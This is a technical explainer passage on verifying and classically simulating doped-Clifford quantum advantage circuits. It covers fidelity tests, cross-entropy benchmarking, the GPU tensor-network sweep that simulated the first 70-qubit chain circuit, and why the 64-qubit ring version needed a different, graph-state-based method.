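If the argument is right, other gates of the same kind in the same places should leave the fidelity almost unchanged. S gates are the easiest to test, because the circuit remains Clifford and direct fidelity estimation still works. With S gates in all 314 places, the experimenters again measured a fidelity of 0.38(1). They got the same value with Z gates, which change the output state only by known signs.

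The fidelity test also works with a few T gates. Each T gate can split Pauli operators into sums, so more operators contribute to the fidelity and each has a smaller value in the ideal state. The experimenters therefore drew 40 operators with probabilities proportional to the squares of their ideal values, and divided each measured average by the ideal value. With five T gates, they obtained a fidelity of 0.42(2). Small values take more runs to measure, so this test took 35 million runs and about two hours of device time, compared with 5 million runs and 24 minutes for five S gates.

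This method fails with 314 T gates because choosing the right operators becomes too hard for a classical computer, and because the operators' ideal values become so small that measuring them would take far too many runs. For tests with more than a few T gates, the experimenters needed a method that works on the output strings.

### The cross-entropy benchmark and the run with 75 T gates

The cross-entropy benchmark (XEB) measures whether a device tends to produce the strings that are most likely in theory. For N samples x₁ to x_N from an n-qubit circuit, the usual linear version is

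XEB = (2ⁿ/N) · Σ p(xᵢ) − 1,

where p(xᵢ) is the ideal probability of the string xᵢ.

In a sufficiently random circuit, some strings are several times as likely as the average and many are much less likely, a pattern called the Porter–Thomas distribution. If z = 2ⁿp is the probability of a string relative to the average, the share of strings with a given z falls off as e⁻ᶻ. Uniformly random strings have an average z of 1 and so score 0. Exact samples favour the likely strings, so they have an average z of 2 and score 1. If a fraction F of the samples are exact and the rest are uniformly random, the mixture scores F, so physicists use XEB to estimate fidelity.

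XEB does not work for the circuit without T gates. All the possible outputs of a Clifford circuit are equally likely, and in this design every string is possible, so even a perfect device would score 0. T gates make some strings more likely than others, which XEB requires. The experimenters found that roughly as many T gates as qubits are enough to bring the output close to the Porter–Thomas distribution. Classical programs can still compute exact probabilities for circuits with about that many T gates.

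They therefore ran the circuit with 75 T gates and obtained 1,197 samples in 856 seconds of device time. Computing the ideal probability of each sample took an average of 54,041 seconds (about 15 hours) with 56 processor threads. These calculations would have taken about two years if run one after another, but the team ran many in parallel. The score was 0.38(4).

| Gates inserted | Method | Fidelity or XEB score |
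|---|---|---|
| **Main experiment** | | |
| none | direct fidelity estimation | 0.38(1) |
| 314 S | direct fidelity estimation | 0.38(1) |
| 314 Z | direct fidelity estimation | 0.38(1) |
| 314 T | lower bound | at least 0.349 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| none | direct fidelity estimation | 0.38(2) |
| 5 T | direct fidelity estimation | 0.42(2) |
| 5 S | direct fidelity estimation | 0.39(2) |
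| 75 T | XEB | 0.38(4) |
| 75 S | direct fidelity estimation | 0.42(2) |
| 314 S | direct fidelity estimation | 0.40(2) |
| 314 T | lower bound | at least 0.335 |

The second experiment used fewer runs for most of its measurements, so its bound for 314 T gates is slightly lower. None of the results shows a significant drop in fidelity when gates are added, but the uncertainties are too large to confirm a loss as small as 1%. The tests mainly rule out a large, unexpected loss.

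XEB tends to overstate the fidelity when readout errors occur, so the experimenters rescaled the score for 75 T gates before comparing it with the other results. XEB can also be misleading if the noise is strong or correlated. Manabe and colleagues used a related formula to compute a score of 0.35 for the first circuit, and that score depends on similar assumptions about noise.

Someone who can compute probabilities can also inflate the score without sampling properly, by computing the probabilities of many strings and submitting only the most likely ones. Kalachev and colleagues show that the most likely tenth of a set of strings would score about 2.3 if the probabilities were exact, more than twice the score of a perfect quantum computer. For Google's 20-layer circuit, they calculated rough probabilities for 2²⁵ strings in four hours on one GPU. The strings they picked scored 0.47%, above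 their target of 0.2%. This trick is easy to detect because all the strings share 28 of their 53 bits, but it shows that a matching score does not prove that a rival has done the sampling task.

No one can compute the score for the revised circuit with all 314 T gates. A full check would need the exact probabilities of all 1,389 strings, without the reduction in work that low fidelity allows. Earlier experiments faced the same problem, and not all relied on extrapolation alone. Hangleiter describes how Quantinuum also ran its circuits forwards and then backwards and measured how often the qubits returned to their starting state. IBM's bound comes from a circuit of the same size with the same pulses, so it is closer to the real experiment than an extrapolation from smaller circuits. But it too comes from other runs, not from the 1,389 strings.

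### Weak points that the experimenters concede

The checks can't detect pure Z errors on T gates, so such errors would lower the fidelity without changing the share of runs that pass. The experimenters acknowledge this but argue that such noise is physically unrealistic and would have shown up in the runs with 5 and 75 T gates.

The S-gate test is stronger evidence on this point. On this hardware, S and T gates differ only in the size of a phase shift that the control software records. If gates of this kind caused undetected Z errors, the 314 S gates should have lowered the fidelity. An error in one of every 4,000 gates would have lowered it by about 0.03, roughly the smallest drop the measurement could detect. The test would miss these errors only if they affected eighth-turn shifts (T gates) but not quarter-turn shifts (S gates).

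In principle, the noise could also match the symmetries of the circuit. If most errors were harmless without T gates, the measured fidelity would be high, but the fidelity with T gates could be much lower. The experimenters reply that the noise would then have to depend on the structure of the whole circuit, not just on its individual gates. Because the one-qubit gates are random, a pattern of errors that is harmless in one circuit is unlikely to be harmless in another. Putting S gates in the 314 places creates a different Clifford circuit on the same hardware, and its fidelity was the same.

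A third concession concerns the statistics. The value of 0.349 relies on a normal approximation, meaning that the average of the 80 measured stabilizers follows a bell curve. Without any assumption about how the values of the 2⁶⁴ stabilizers are distributed, the lower limit on the measured fidelity is only 0.11. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers the worst possible distribution of values between −1 and 1. For 80 values at 95% confidence, the inequality allows an error of

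√(2 · ln 20 / 80) ≈ 0.27.

The experimenters answer that the fidelity is above zero even in this worst case. Their data also look far from the worst case. The 80 stabilizers together had about 7,700 accepted runs, and chance alone would give a standard error of about 0.01 for that many independent results of +1 or −1. The reported standard error is about the same size, so the stabilizers can't have differed very much from one another.

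If the fidelity were 0.11, a classical rival would need 153 exact samples from the revised circuit instead of 485, about a third as many. Producing them would still be infeasible if each one takes as much computation as the estimates indicate, so the dispute over fidelity matters much less than the computation needed for a single exact sample.

Statistical arguments cannot protect against a dishonest operator. The experimenters describe their bound as device-dependent, and someone who received only the 1,389 strings could not tell whether they came from the circuit. Other researchers have proposed circuits with hidden secrets that a classical computer can check, but doped Clifford sampling has none.

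### From amplitudes to samples

Most of the classical methods considered for these circuits compute the amplitudes of chosen bitstrings, so they need an extra step to draw samples.

The simplest approach is rejection sampling. The rival picks a string at random, computes its probability p, and accepts it with probability z/M, where z = 2ⁿp as before and M is a fixed cutoff. It accepts every string with z above M. With M = 10, a string with z = 0.5 has a 5% chance of acceptance and one with z = 3 has a 30% chance. If the rival rejects a string, it picks another and repeats the process.

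The rival accepts one string in ten on average, so it computes about ten amplitudes per sample. The cutoff makes strings with z above 10 appear slightly less often than they should. Manabe and colleagues put the total variation distance, the most this error can change the probability of any set of outcomes, at 0.000045. For the revised circuit, rejection sampling would require roughly 4,850 amplitudes.

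Batched sampling avoids most of this work. Some calculations can leave a few output bits open and return the amplitudes for all their values at once, with little more work than a single amplitude takes. The rival fixes the other bits at random and picks one string from the batch according to the strings' probabilities, so every batch yields a sample. Suppose two bits remain open and the four strings have z values of 0.3, 1.2, 2.0 and 0.5. These add up to 4.0, so the rival picks the strings with probabilities of 7.5%, 30%, 50% and 12.5%.

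The method is slightly inaccurate because it treats all choices of the fixed bits as equally likely, when some are more likely than others. Larger batches reduce the error because high and low probabilities average out. With eight open bits, a batch has 256 strings, and its total probability typically differs from the average by about 6%. Manabe and colleagues calculate that this gives a total variation distance of about 0.025, which is small compared with the 65% of strings that a classical rival may replace with random bits.

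A rival who wants greater accuracy can combine the two methods. Villalonga and colleagues apply the rejection rule to the strings of a batch in random order until they accept one. With M = 10, a batch of 30 strings yields a sample 95.8% of the time, and a batch of 60 does 99.8% of the time. In their simulations of circuits for an earlier Google processor, computing the amplitudes for a batch of 30 took only about 10% more computation than computing a single amplitude. Kalachev and colleagues instead accept or reject whole batches according to their total probability. They use about two batches of 64 strings per sample, which makes the error negligible.

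The revised circuit therefore requires about 485 batches if leaving bits open takes little extra computation, and up to ten times as many amplitudes if it doesn't. Manabe and colleagues proved that leaving bits open adds little computation for open chains like the first circuit, but their proof does not cover rings. Martiel and colleagues estimate the work needed for a single output probability, which favours the classical side because it leaves out the number of batches or amplitudes that sampling requires. A classical rival could reduce the total work by reusing parts of the calculation between samples, as Kalachev and colleagues did for Google's circuits. But the total can't fall below the work for one batch, so the simulation is infeasible if computing even a single amplitude is.

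### Storing the whole state

The most direct simulation, which needs none of these sampling methods, stores every amplitude in memory, updates the amplitudes gate by gate, and then draws as many samples as required from the final probabilities. Producing the 485 exact samples this way would take hardly more computation than producing one. The time per gate is proportional to the number of amplitudes, which neither entanglement nor T gates increase.

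The obstacle is memory. At eight bytes per amplitude, the revised circuit would need

2⁶⁴ × 8 bytes = 2⁶⁷ bytes = 128 exbibytes,

or about 148 million terabytes. The leading supercomputers have memories of the order of ten petabytes, which is 10,000 terabytes and roughly 15,000 times too small. Manabe and colleagues put the combined memory of 1,024 NVIDIA H100 GPUs at about 80 terabytes. At that rate, storing the state would take nearly two billion GPUs. They also cite a 45-qubit simulation from 2017 that used half a petabyte, and the revised circuit would need more than 250,000 times as much.

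More compact number formats would not close such a gap. Storing each amplitude in four bytes instead of eight would only halve the memory, the same saving as removing one qubit.

These figures rule out only the most direct method, storing the full quantum state. Manabe and colleagues simulated the first circuit without storing its full state, which would have taken 64 times as much memory because that circuit has six more qubits.

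## How the first circuit was simulated on 256 GPUs

Manabe and colleagues rewrote the first circuit as a tensor network, a collection of small arrays of numbers joined by shared indices. Multiplying the arrays (contracting the network) gives the amplitude of one output string. The order of multiplication doesn't change the answer, but it greatly affects the memory and time required. For this circuit, a good order reduces the largest array from 2⁷⁰ numbers to 2³⁵.

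### Splitting a CZ gate in two

A CZ gate leaves its second qubit alone if the first is 0 and applies a Z to it if the first is 1. As a formula,

CZ = |0⟩⟨0| ⊗ I + |1⟩⟨1| ⊗ Z.

Here |0⟩⟨0| keeps only the part of the state in which the first qubit is 0, and |1⟩⟨1| keeps only the part in which it is 1. The sign ⊗ separates the operation on the first qubit from the operation on the second. The gate is therefore a sum of two terms, each of which acts on the two qubits separately.

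Let the index α be 0 for the first term and 1 for the second. Two arrays that share this index, one for each qubit, can then replace the gate. Each array has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries, one for each combination of α and the qubit's values before and after the gate.

For example, suppose two qubits start at 0 and pass through a Hadamard gate each, then a CZ gate, then another Hadamard gate each. To find the amplitude of the output 00, one can work out what each qubit contributes for each value of α:

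| | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First qubit | ½ | ½ |
| Second qubit | 1 | 0 |

The last entry is 0 because a Z between two Hadamard gates acts as an X, which turns the second qubit into a 1. Contracting the two rows means multiplying the entries in each column and adding the results:

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The amplitude is ½, so the output 00 has a probability of ¼.

The same replacement turns the 2,415 CZ gates of the first circuit into 4,830 arrays. Each array links to the ones before and after it on the same qubit, and to its partner on the neighbouring qubit. The one-qubit gates, the initial 0s and the chosen output bits all merge into the nearest array without adding links. The classical calculation can leave out the 27 check qubits and their 454 CZ gates, because they have no effect on an error-free run.

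The network forms a rectangular grid, with one row for each of the 70 qubits and time running from left to right. The CZ layers alternate between two patterns, so two neighbouring qubits interact only in every other layer, and the 70 layers give 35 links between each pair of neighbouring rows.

### Why the order matters

Ordinary matrix multiplication is a small example of how the order of operations affects the amount of computation. Let A and B be tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and v a list of 1,000 numbers. To compute ABv, multiplying A by B first and then by v takes about a billion multiplications, while multiplying B by v first and then A by the result takes two million.

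In a tensor network, merging two arrays removes the indices they share and keeps the rest. Every index here has two values, so an array with m indices has 2ᵐ entries. The contraction width is the largest m that occurs during the contraction.

Merging the arrays in the most obvious order, forward in time and layer by layer, would produce an array far too large to store. After each layer, the merged array would have one open index for each of the 70 qubits, so it would be the full quantum state.

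Manabe and colleagues instead worked along the chain. They merged all the arrays of qubit 1, then added those of qubit 2, and continued to qubit 70. After each qubit was complete, the only open indices were the 35 links to the next one.

The merged array plays the same role as the row for the first qubit in the small example. It holds the joint contribution of all the qubits on one side for every combination of α values in the 35 CZ gates between two neighbours. The rest of the calculation needs no other information about those qubits. Manabe and colleagues cite a 2009 paper that applied the same idea to infinite chains.

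### A chain with eight layers

Eight layers can be followed by hand. A CZ gate acts on qubits 1 and 2 in layers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and on qubits 2 and 3 in layers 1, 3, 5 and 7.

Qubit 1 has four arrays. Merging them leaves four open links to qubit 2, so the result has 2⁴ = 16 entries. The sweep then adds the eight arrays of qubit 2, starting from the end of the circuit:

| Layers added on qubit 2 | Open links to qubit 1 | Open links along qubit 2 | Open links to qubit 3 | Total |
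|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 and 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The total stays at four only if the steps follow this schedule. Adding layer 7 by itself would open a link to qubit 3 before layer 6 closed one to qubit 1, so the array would briefly have five indices and 32 entries. The program avoids this by merging the arrays of layers 7 and 6 before adding the result to the large array.

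Starting the sweep at the wrong end of a qubit would also create a fifth index. The last array on qubit 2 closes a link to qubit 1, so the sweep runs backwards in time along qubit 2. The first array on qubit 3 closes a link to qubit 2, so the sweep runs forwards there, and the direction keeps alternating down the chain.

After qubit 2, the merged array again has four open links, now to qubit 3, and the process repeats. Merging the final qubit closes the last links and leaves a single number, the amplitude. The largest array has 16 entries whether the chain has 10 qubits or 70.

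### From eight layers to seventy

In general, the largest array has 2^(d/2) entries for a circuit with an even number of layers d. Manabe and colleagues proved this for chains of n qubits with n at least 4 and d between 7 and 2n. For the first circuit, at eight bytes per entry, it comes to

2³⁵ × 8 bytes = 2³⁸ bytes = 256 GiB,

or about 34 billion entries. That is too much for one GPU, but it fits in a single server with eight of them.

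The work grows in proportion to n × d × 2^(d/2), where n is the number of qubits and d is the number of layers. For the first circuit, it comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications per amplitude. Ten times as many qubits at the same depth would take about ten times the work and no extra memory for the largest array, but two more layers would double the memory and slightly more than double the work. The difficulty of this calculation therefore depended mainly on the circuit's 70 layers and very little on the 70 qubits in IBM's announcement.

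Manabe and colleagues also tested shallower versions of the circuit on a GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. For a version with 60 layers and all 70 qubits, the largest array took up 8 GiB and total memory use peaked at 9.2 GiB.

### Why the circuit was open to this method

The experimenters had designed the first circuit to resist several other simulation methods. It has too many qubits for a classical computer to store the state, too much entanglement for most compressed descriptions of the state, and too many T gates for Clifford-based methods. None of these features increases the computation needed for the sweep along the chain.

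A T gate acts on one qubit, so it merges into a neighbouring array, where it changes some of the numbers but adds no index. The program multiplies those numbers in the same way whether they came from a Clifford gate or a T gate, so the number and positions of the T gates don't affect how long the calculation takes. It would take as long with no T gates, or with one after every CZ gate, as with 468. For a circuit without T gates, the sweep would be very wasteful, since Clifford bookkeeping can handle such a circuit almost instantly.

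Entanglement is not an obstacle for the sweep either, but for a different reason. Martiel and colleagues split the 70 qubits into two groups in 10⁸ random ways and calculated the entanglement between the groups. The lowest value was 30, out of a maximum of 35. Entanglement this strong is an obstacle for a program that has to describe all the qubits at one moment, but the sweep never does that.

The sweep depends on the chain having a loose end where the calculation can start, and on each CZ gate splitting into only two terms. A general two-qubit gate splits into four, so each link would have four possible values instead of two. Manabe and colleagues calculate that the largest array would then have 2⁶⁹ entries, far more than any existing computer can store.

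The experimenters could not simply have switched to such gates. A general two-qubit gate is not a Clifford gate, so it would turn a single Pauli error into a sum of several, and the spacetime checks would no longer work in their present form. Some Clifford gates also split into four terms, but the processor might need several CZ gates to perform each one, which would add noise. The chain also made error detection easier, because it left places beside it free for check qubits. The choices that made the samples accurate therefore helped make the circuit easy to contract.

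### The run on 256 GPUs

Manabe and colleagues used 32 servers, or nodes, each with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each node worked on one contraction at a time and divided the 256 GiB array among its GPUs, with 32 GiB on each. In most steps, each GPU worked on its own part separately, but the GPUs had to exchange data when a step involved an index along which the array was divided.

To reduce the number of passes over the large array, the program merged groups of small arrays, then combined each group with the large array in a single step. This slightly changed the order in which the arrays were combined but did not increase the size of the largest array.

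The simulation ran one contraction for each of IBM's 2,051 published samples. Each contraction left eight output bits open and returned 256 amplitudes, including the one for the published string. Thirty-one nodes processed 64 strings each, and the last processed 67. The first contraction on a node took 54.6 seconds on average, and later ones took 32.2 seconds. The first took longer because the program had to set up its plan and working memory.

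The longest of the 32 jobs took 37 minutes and 16 seconds. The published time of 37.3 minutes is the length of this job, and it applies only if all 32 nodes are available at once. Running 256 GPUs for that long comes to about 159 GPU-hours. At the same speed, a single node would have needed about 18.5 hours for all 2,051 contractions.

The program stored each amplitude as a pair of four-byte numbers. For depths up to 56 layers, Manabe and colleagues repeated the calculation with eight-byte numbers and compared the probabilities within a batch. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities was below one millionth, so rounding errors are negligible compared with the noise in the quantum samples.

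### Checking the samples and producing new ones

The 37.3 minutes is the measured time for checking IBM's samples. Checking them takes more computation than imitating them, because it requires an exact probability for every string, while matching the experiment's fidelity requires only 583 exact samples.

The estimate of 10.6 minutes for this smaller job follows from the measured times. Dividing 583 contractions among 32 nodes gives at most 19 per node, which would take

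54.6 + 18 × 32.2 ≈ 634 seconds ≈ 10.6 minutes.

Manabe and colleagues did not carry out this second run, but the estimate is safe because each contraction in the measured run already returned the 256 amplitudes that batched sampling needs to draw one new string.

The 583 contractions would take 5.2 hours on one eight-GPU node. They are independent of one another, so running them on more than 32 nodes would take less than 10.6 minutes.

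### The score of IBM's samples

With the exact probabilities, Manabe and colleagues could score the 2,051 strings themselves. They used a logarithmic version of the cross-entropy benchmark:

log-XEB = γ + (1/N) · Σ ln zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the probability of the i-th string relative to the average, N is the number of strings, and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. If the probabilities follow the Porter–Thomas distribution, ln z averages −0.577 for uniformly random strings and 0.423 for exact samples. Adding γ turns these averages into scores of 0 and 1.

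IBM's strings had an average ln z of about −0.227, which gives a score of 0.350. The 95% interval is 0.298 to 0.403, assuming the strings are independent draws. The score is about 13 standard errors above 0, so the strings clearly carry information about the circuit.

The experimenters had put the fidelity at 0.284 or higher, based on a measured value of 0.32(1) for the circuit without T gates. The XEB score agrees with both figures. This agreement is useful because the score comes from the published strings, while the experimenters' figures came from other runs. But an XEB score indicates fidelity only under assumptions about the noise.

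The simulation refuted the hardness claim for the first circuit, but it also lends some support to the fidelity bound for the revised circuit, because the experimenters obtained that bound on the same processor with the same method.

### Why the first estimate missed the sweep

In the first version of their paper, Martiel and colleagues estimated that producing the samples would be "infeasible for current tensor-network and stabilizer-based algorithms". For tensor networks, they had relied on a general-purpose program called cotengra to find the order in which to contract the arrays. It tries many orders and improves the promising ones step by step, but with 4,830 arrays it can examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

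The experimenters ran two searches for the first circuit. With no limit on memory, the best order created an array of 2⁴³ entries, 256 times as many as the sweep needs. The other search capped the largest array at 2³⁰ entries (8 GiB), about a tenth of one H100's memory. Cotengra could stay under that cap only by slicing the contraction into many smaller jobs, which greatly increased the total work. The sweep needs 2³⁵ entries, which is between these two sizes, and neither search found the sweep.

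The factor of 256 compares the numbers of entries, and Manabe and colleagues caution that the two teams may not have set up their networks or counted memory in exactly the same way. Manabe's team got a similar outcome in its own trials with cotengra, letting the program search until 128 attempts in a row had brought no improvement. For shallow circuits, cotengra sometimes found orders that needed slightly less computation than the sweep. Its orders compared less well as the number of layers grew, and at 70 layers they needed much more computation and memory than the sweep.

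Martiel and colleagues attributed the difficulty partly to the circuit's "grid-like structure", but the sweep works because the grid is regular. Counting the CZ gates between two neighbouring qubits would have suggested the sweep, since 35 gates give 35 links and an array of about 2³⁵ entries.

Even by the larger estimate, memory alone did not make the simulation "infeasible". An array of 2⁴³ entries takes up about 70 terabytes, which would just fit in the combined memory of 1,024 H100 GPUs. Pan and Gu had already contracted tensor networks on that many GPUs. The order that cotengra found would also have required more computation than the sweep.

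This kind of search can only give an upper limit on the memory a calculation needs, because it may miss a better order. Ruling out a better order requires an exact method, so Manabe and colleagues used Ratcatcher, an algorithm that Seymour and Thomas published in 1994.

Every array that appears during a contraction stands for a group of the original arrays, and its indices are the links between that group and the rest of the network. The contraction width is the largest number of such links for any group. Ratcatcher determines whether any contraction order can keep this number below a given limit. It works for networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, such as the first circuit's grid, and its running time grows only as a power of the network's size.

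Manabe and colleagues applied Ratcatcher to 70-qubit chains with 10, 20 and so on up to 70 layers. In every case, it ruled out all widths below that of the sweep, so 35 is the minimum width for the first circuit. Ratcatcher does not directly supply an order that achieves the minimum. Reconstructing one from repeated runs can take time that grows as the fourth power of the number of arrays, so writing down the sweep is much easier.

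The proof of minimality applies to contractions of this particular network without slicing. It does not exclude a cheaper simulation of a different kind.

### Comparison with Google's 2019 circuit

Classical computers took longer to overtake Google's 53-qubit experiment. The quantum processor needed 200 seconds for its task, according to *Revisiting Quantum Supremacy* (2025). About two years later, Kalachev and colleagues simulated the experiment on only 32 GPUs, but the run took 14.5 days, thousands of times as long as Google's. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which Pan co-authored, then reported a simulation on 1,432 GPUs that was seven times faster than the quantum processor.

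Kalachev and colleagues used about 11,000 GPU-hours, while the projected 583 contractions of IBM's first circuit would take about 42. The H100 is several times faster than the older V100 GPUs they used, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

Google's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, so the network has three dimensions, counting time, and a simulation can't sweep along a single line of qubits. Google's two-qubit gates also split into four terms instead of two. But the circuit has only 20 layers, and its low fidelity reduced the work of simulating it far more than was the case for IBM's first circuit. The higher fidelity of IBM's circuit did little to make it harder to simulate, because each exact sample took only half a minute on one server.

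## Why the same method fails on the revised circuit

The sweep that simulated the first circuit starts from a loose end of the chain, but the revised circuit is a ring and has no loose end. Computing one of its amplitudes this way would take about two million GPU-years. But classical computers can now sample from the revised circuit with another method, which exploits the positions of its T gates. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, drew 1,389 samples from it on eight GPUs in 864 seconds. The quantum processor took about as long, and its samples are less accurate.

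### What closing the chain does to the sweep

In the chain with eight layers, merging the arrays of qubit 1 left four open links, all to qubit 2. Suppose the chain has ten qubits, and a CZ gate also joins qubit 10 to qubit 1 in every other layer. Merging the arrays of qubit 1 then leaves four links to qubit 2 and four to qubit 10. The sweep can still move on to qubit 2, qubit 3 and so on, but the links to qubit 10 stay open until it reaches qubit 10, so the largest array has 2⁸ = 256 entries instead of 16.

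Closing a chain with d layers into a ring therefore raises the number of open links from d/2 to d, which squares the size of the largest array. If the circuit has more layers than qubits, working forward in time takes less memory, with one open link per qubit. Manabe and colleagues therefore give the width of a ring as the smaller of n and d. For the revised circuit, with 64 qubits and 73 layers, the width is 64. An array of 2⁶⁴ entries is as large as the full quantum state, so the sweep no longer saves memory over the most direct simulation.

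They also used the Ratcatcher algorithm to test whether another contraction order has a smaller width. It found none, but they report this only for even numbers of qubits and layers. The revised circuit has 73 layers, so these tests don't prove that 64 is its minimum width. A slightly lower minimum would make little practical difference, because the width would have to fall to 43 for the largest array to fit on 1,024 GPUs.

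### Cutting the ring open

Slicing can reduce the memory. Fixing the index α of a CZ gate keeps only one of its two terms, which removes the link between the two qubits. If a program fixes α for every CZ gate between one pair of neighbouring qubits, the ring becomes an open chain and the sweep works again. The program must repeat the sweep for every combination of fixed values and add up the results. In the ten-qubit example, four gates join qubits 10 and 1, so the program contracts 2⁴ = 16 chains, and the largest array in each has 16 entries.

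Manabe and colleagues worked out the price for 70 qubits and 70 layers, the size of the first circuit:

| Layout | Contraction width | Operations per amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Open chain | 35 | 2^48.22 |
| Ring, uncut | 70 | 2^83.22 |
| Ring, cut open by slicing | 35 | 2^83.22 |

Cutting the ring brings the largest array back to 256 GiB, but leaves 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) chains to compute. One chain of this size took 32 seconds on a server with eight GPUs, so computing a single amplitude of the ring would take that server about 35,000 years.

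Slicing the ring adds almost no operations, but open chains are much harder to slice. The smallest open chain that would not fit in the memory of 1,024 H100s has 44 qubits and 87 layers, and its largest array is only twice the size that would fit. To halve that array, the program cotengra fixed 18 indices, which created 262,144 separate jobs with a projected running time of 739 days.

### Two million GPU-years for one amplitude

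For one output probability of the revised circuit, Manabe and colleagues estimate 10^25.93 operations, or about 8.5 × 10²⁵, with no array larger than 2⁴³ entries. A simple calculation gives the same figure. In 73 alternating layers, some pairs of neighbours share 37 CZ gates and others 36. Cutting the ring at a pair with 36 gates leaves 2³⁶ chains. Each has a largest array of 2³⁷ entries and takes about 3.8 times as much work as the first circuit, or 2^50.15 operations. The total is

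2³⁶ × 2^50.15 = 2^86.15 ≈ 10^25.93.

The measured run on the first circuit gives a rough idea of how long this would take. Eight H100s performed 2^48.22 operations, about 3.3 × 10¹⁴, in 32 seconds. At the same speed, one amplitude of the revised circuit would take

(8.5 × 10²⁵ / 3.3 × 10¹⁴) × 32 seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10¹² seconds,

which is about 260,000 years on eight GPUs, or 2.1 million GPU-years. This is an extrapolation, not a published running time. It assumes that every GPU keeps up the speed of the measured run and that the separate chains can't share any work. Manabe and colleagues use a higher speed per GPU in their own projections, which would lower the figure to about 1.2 million GPU-years if each complex multiplication and addition counts as eight ordinary operations.

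A rival needs about 485 exact samples to match the experiment. If each sample takes one contraction, the total is about a billion GPU-years.

Much of this work is needed only to save memory. With room for 2⁶⁴ entries, the method would need about 2⁷⁷ operations, roughly 500 times fewer, which would take about 4,000 GPU-years at the same speed. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs could do that much arithmetic in five months, but no existing machine could hold the array.

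### What 1,024 GPUs could do in a day

Manabe and colleagues also worked out for which circuits 1,024 H100s could compute one exact amplitude within a day. For open chains of CZ gates, memory limits the depth to 86 layers. For rings with many qubits, the limit is about 53 layers. Slicing keeps memory use small there, but each additional layer roughly doubles the number of operations.

The revised circuit is 20 layers beyond the limit for rings. At the speed assumed for the map, computing one amplitude would take all 1,024 GPUs about 1,200 years. Faster chips or a larger cluster would not close this gap soon. However, the map covers only contractions that treat the numbers in the arrays as arbitrary, and most of the numbers in a doped Clifford circuit follow a pattern.

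### The experimenters' own evidence

Martiel and colleagues also ran cotengra on the revised circuit. With no limit on memory, the best order it found required an array of 2⁷¹ entries, 128 times as many as the full quantum state has, so the search had missed an order that uses far less memory. When they capped the largest array at 2³⁰ entries, the number of operations rose further.

They also argued from entanglement. Without its T gates, the revised circuit prepares a graph state, which can be drawn as 64 dots joined by lines. The entanglement between two groups of dots can be calculated from a table with a row for each dot in one group and a column for each dot in the other. The table has a 1 wherever a line joins the two dots and a 0 everywhere else. The number of independent rows, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, is called the cut rank and equals the entanglement in bits.

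For example, suppose each of three dots has lines to the same two dots on the other side. There are six lines, but the three rows are identical, so the cut rank is 1. After processing the three dots, a simulation needs to store only one bit about them, which records whether an odd or even number of them are 1. In general, a cut rank of r requires a table with 2^r entries.

Martiel and colleagues tried 10⁸ random divisions of the 64 qubits, and the lowest cut rank they found was 27, out of a maximum of 32. They argue that a simulator exploiting that cut would need at least 2²⁷ operations, and that an attacker would also have to find cuts of low rank. They acknowledge that a random search gives only an upper limit on the true minimum. There are about 9 × 10¹⁷ ways to split 64 qubits into equal halves, so the search covered at most about one in nine billion.

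Chance alone would also produce the value of 27. About one in ten million random tables with 32 rows and 32 columns falls five short of full rank, and about one in 20 billion falls six short. A hundred million tries should therefore find about ten cuts of rank 27 and almost certainly none of rank 26. The same search on the first circuit gave 30 out of 35, again five short. The result suggests that typical cuts of the graph resemble random tables, but it reveals little about the carefully chosen cuts that an attacker would use.

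Even taken at face value, a cut rank of 27 is too small to show that simulation is infeasible. A laptop can perform 2²⁷ operations, about 134 million, in around a second. Martiel and colleagues also cite a method whose operation count can grow as 2^(2r), where r is the cut rank, which would be 2⁵⁴ operations here. Eight GPUs would finish those in half an hour at the speed of the measured run. The cut rank of 27 describes the circuit without T gates, so the case for hardness depends on how much harder the T gates make the simulation.

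High entanglement can even make classical sampling easier. In April 2026, the experimenters posted a separate 70-qubit experiment with no T gates inside the circuit, in which they rotated each qubit just before measuring it. They estimated that some classical methods would need up to 10²⁵ seconds. Qiu and colleagues found a way to split the 70 qubits into halves with the maximum entanglement of 35 bits, so that either half on its own yields completely random bits. They therefore chose the 35 bits of one half at random and computed only the 2³⁵ amplitudes of the other half. Eight GPUs produced 1,726 exact samples in 1,265 seconds, compared with 1,950 seconds for the quantum processor. T gates inside a circuit block this shortcut, so the revised circuit required a different method.

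### How the revised circuit was simulated

The experimenters posted the revised circuit on the Quantum Advantage Tracker on 11 September 2026. Eleven days later, K. Renaud posted exact probabilities for the quantum processor's samples and the program that computed them. Qiu and colleagues built on this program to generate new samples.

The method moves each T gate onto an extra qubit. Suppose a data qubit has amplitudes a for 0 and b for 1, and the extra qubit starts at 0. A CNOT gate, a Clifford gate that flips the extra qubit if the data qubit is 1, produces the state

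a|00⟩ + b|11⟩.

The program then removes the extra qubit by multiplying the part in which it is 1 by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a turn, and adding the two parts. This leaves

a|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4) b|1⟩,

which is exactly the effect of a T gate.

If the program postpones all these removals to the end, everything before them is a Clifford circuit on 64 + 314 = 378 qubits. Its output is equivalent to a graph state with 378 dots, and an amplitude of the original circuit is a sum over the values of the 314 extra qubits. The program processes the dots one at a time, keeping a table with 2^r entries at each step, where r is the cut rank between the dots already processed and the rest. The largest r is the width of the order.

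Renaud found an order of width 36, compared with 64 for the ring sweep. This does not contradict the minimum widths that Ratcatcher certified, because Ratcatcher counts every link as if it carried independent information. The cut rank can be lower because the pattern in the Clifford gates makes many of the links redundant.

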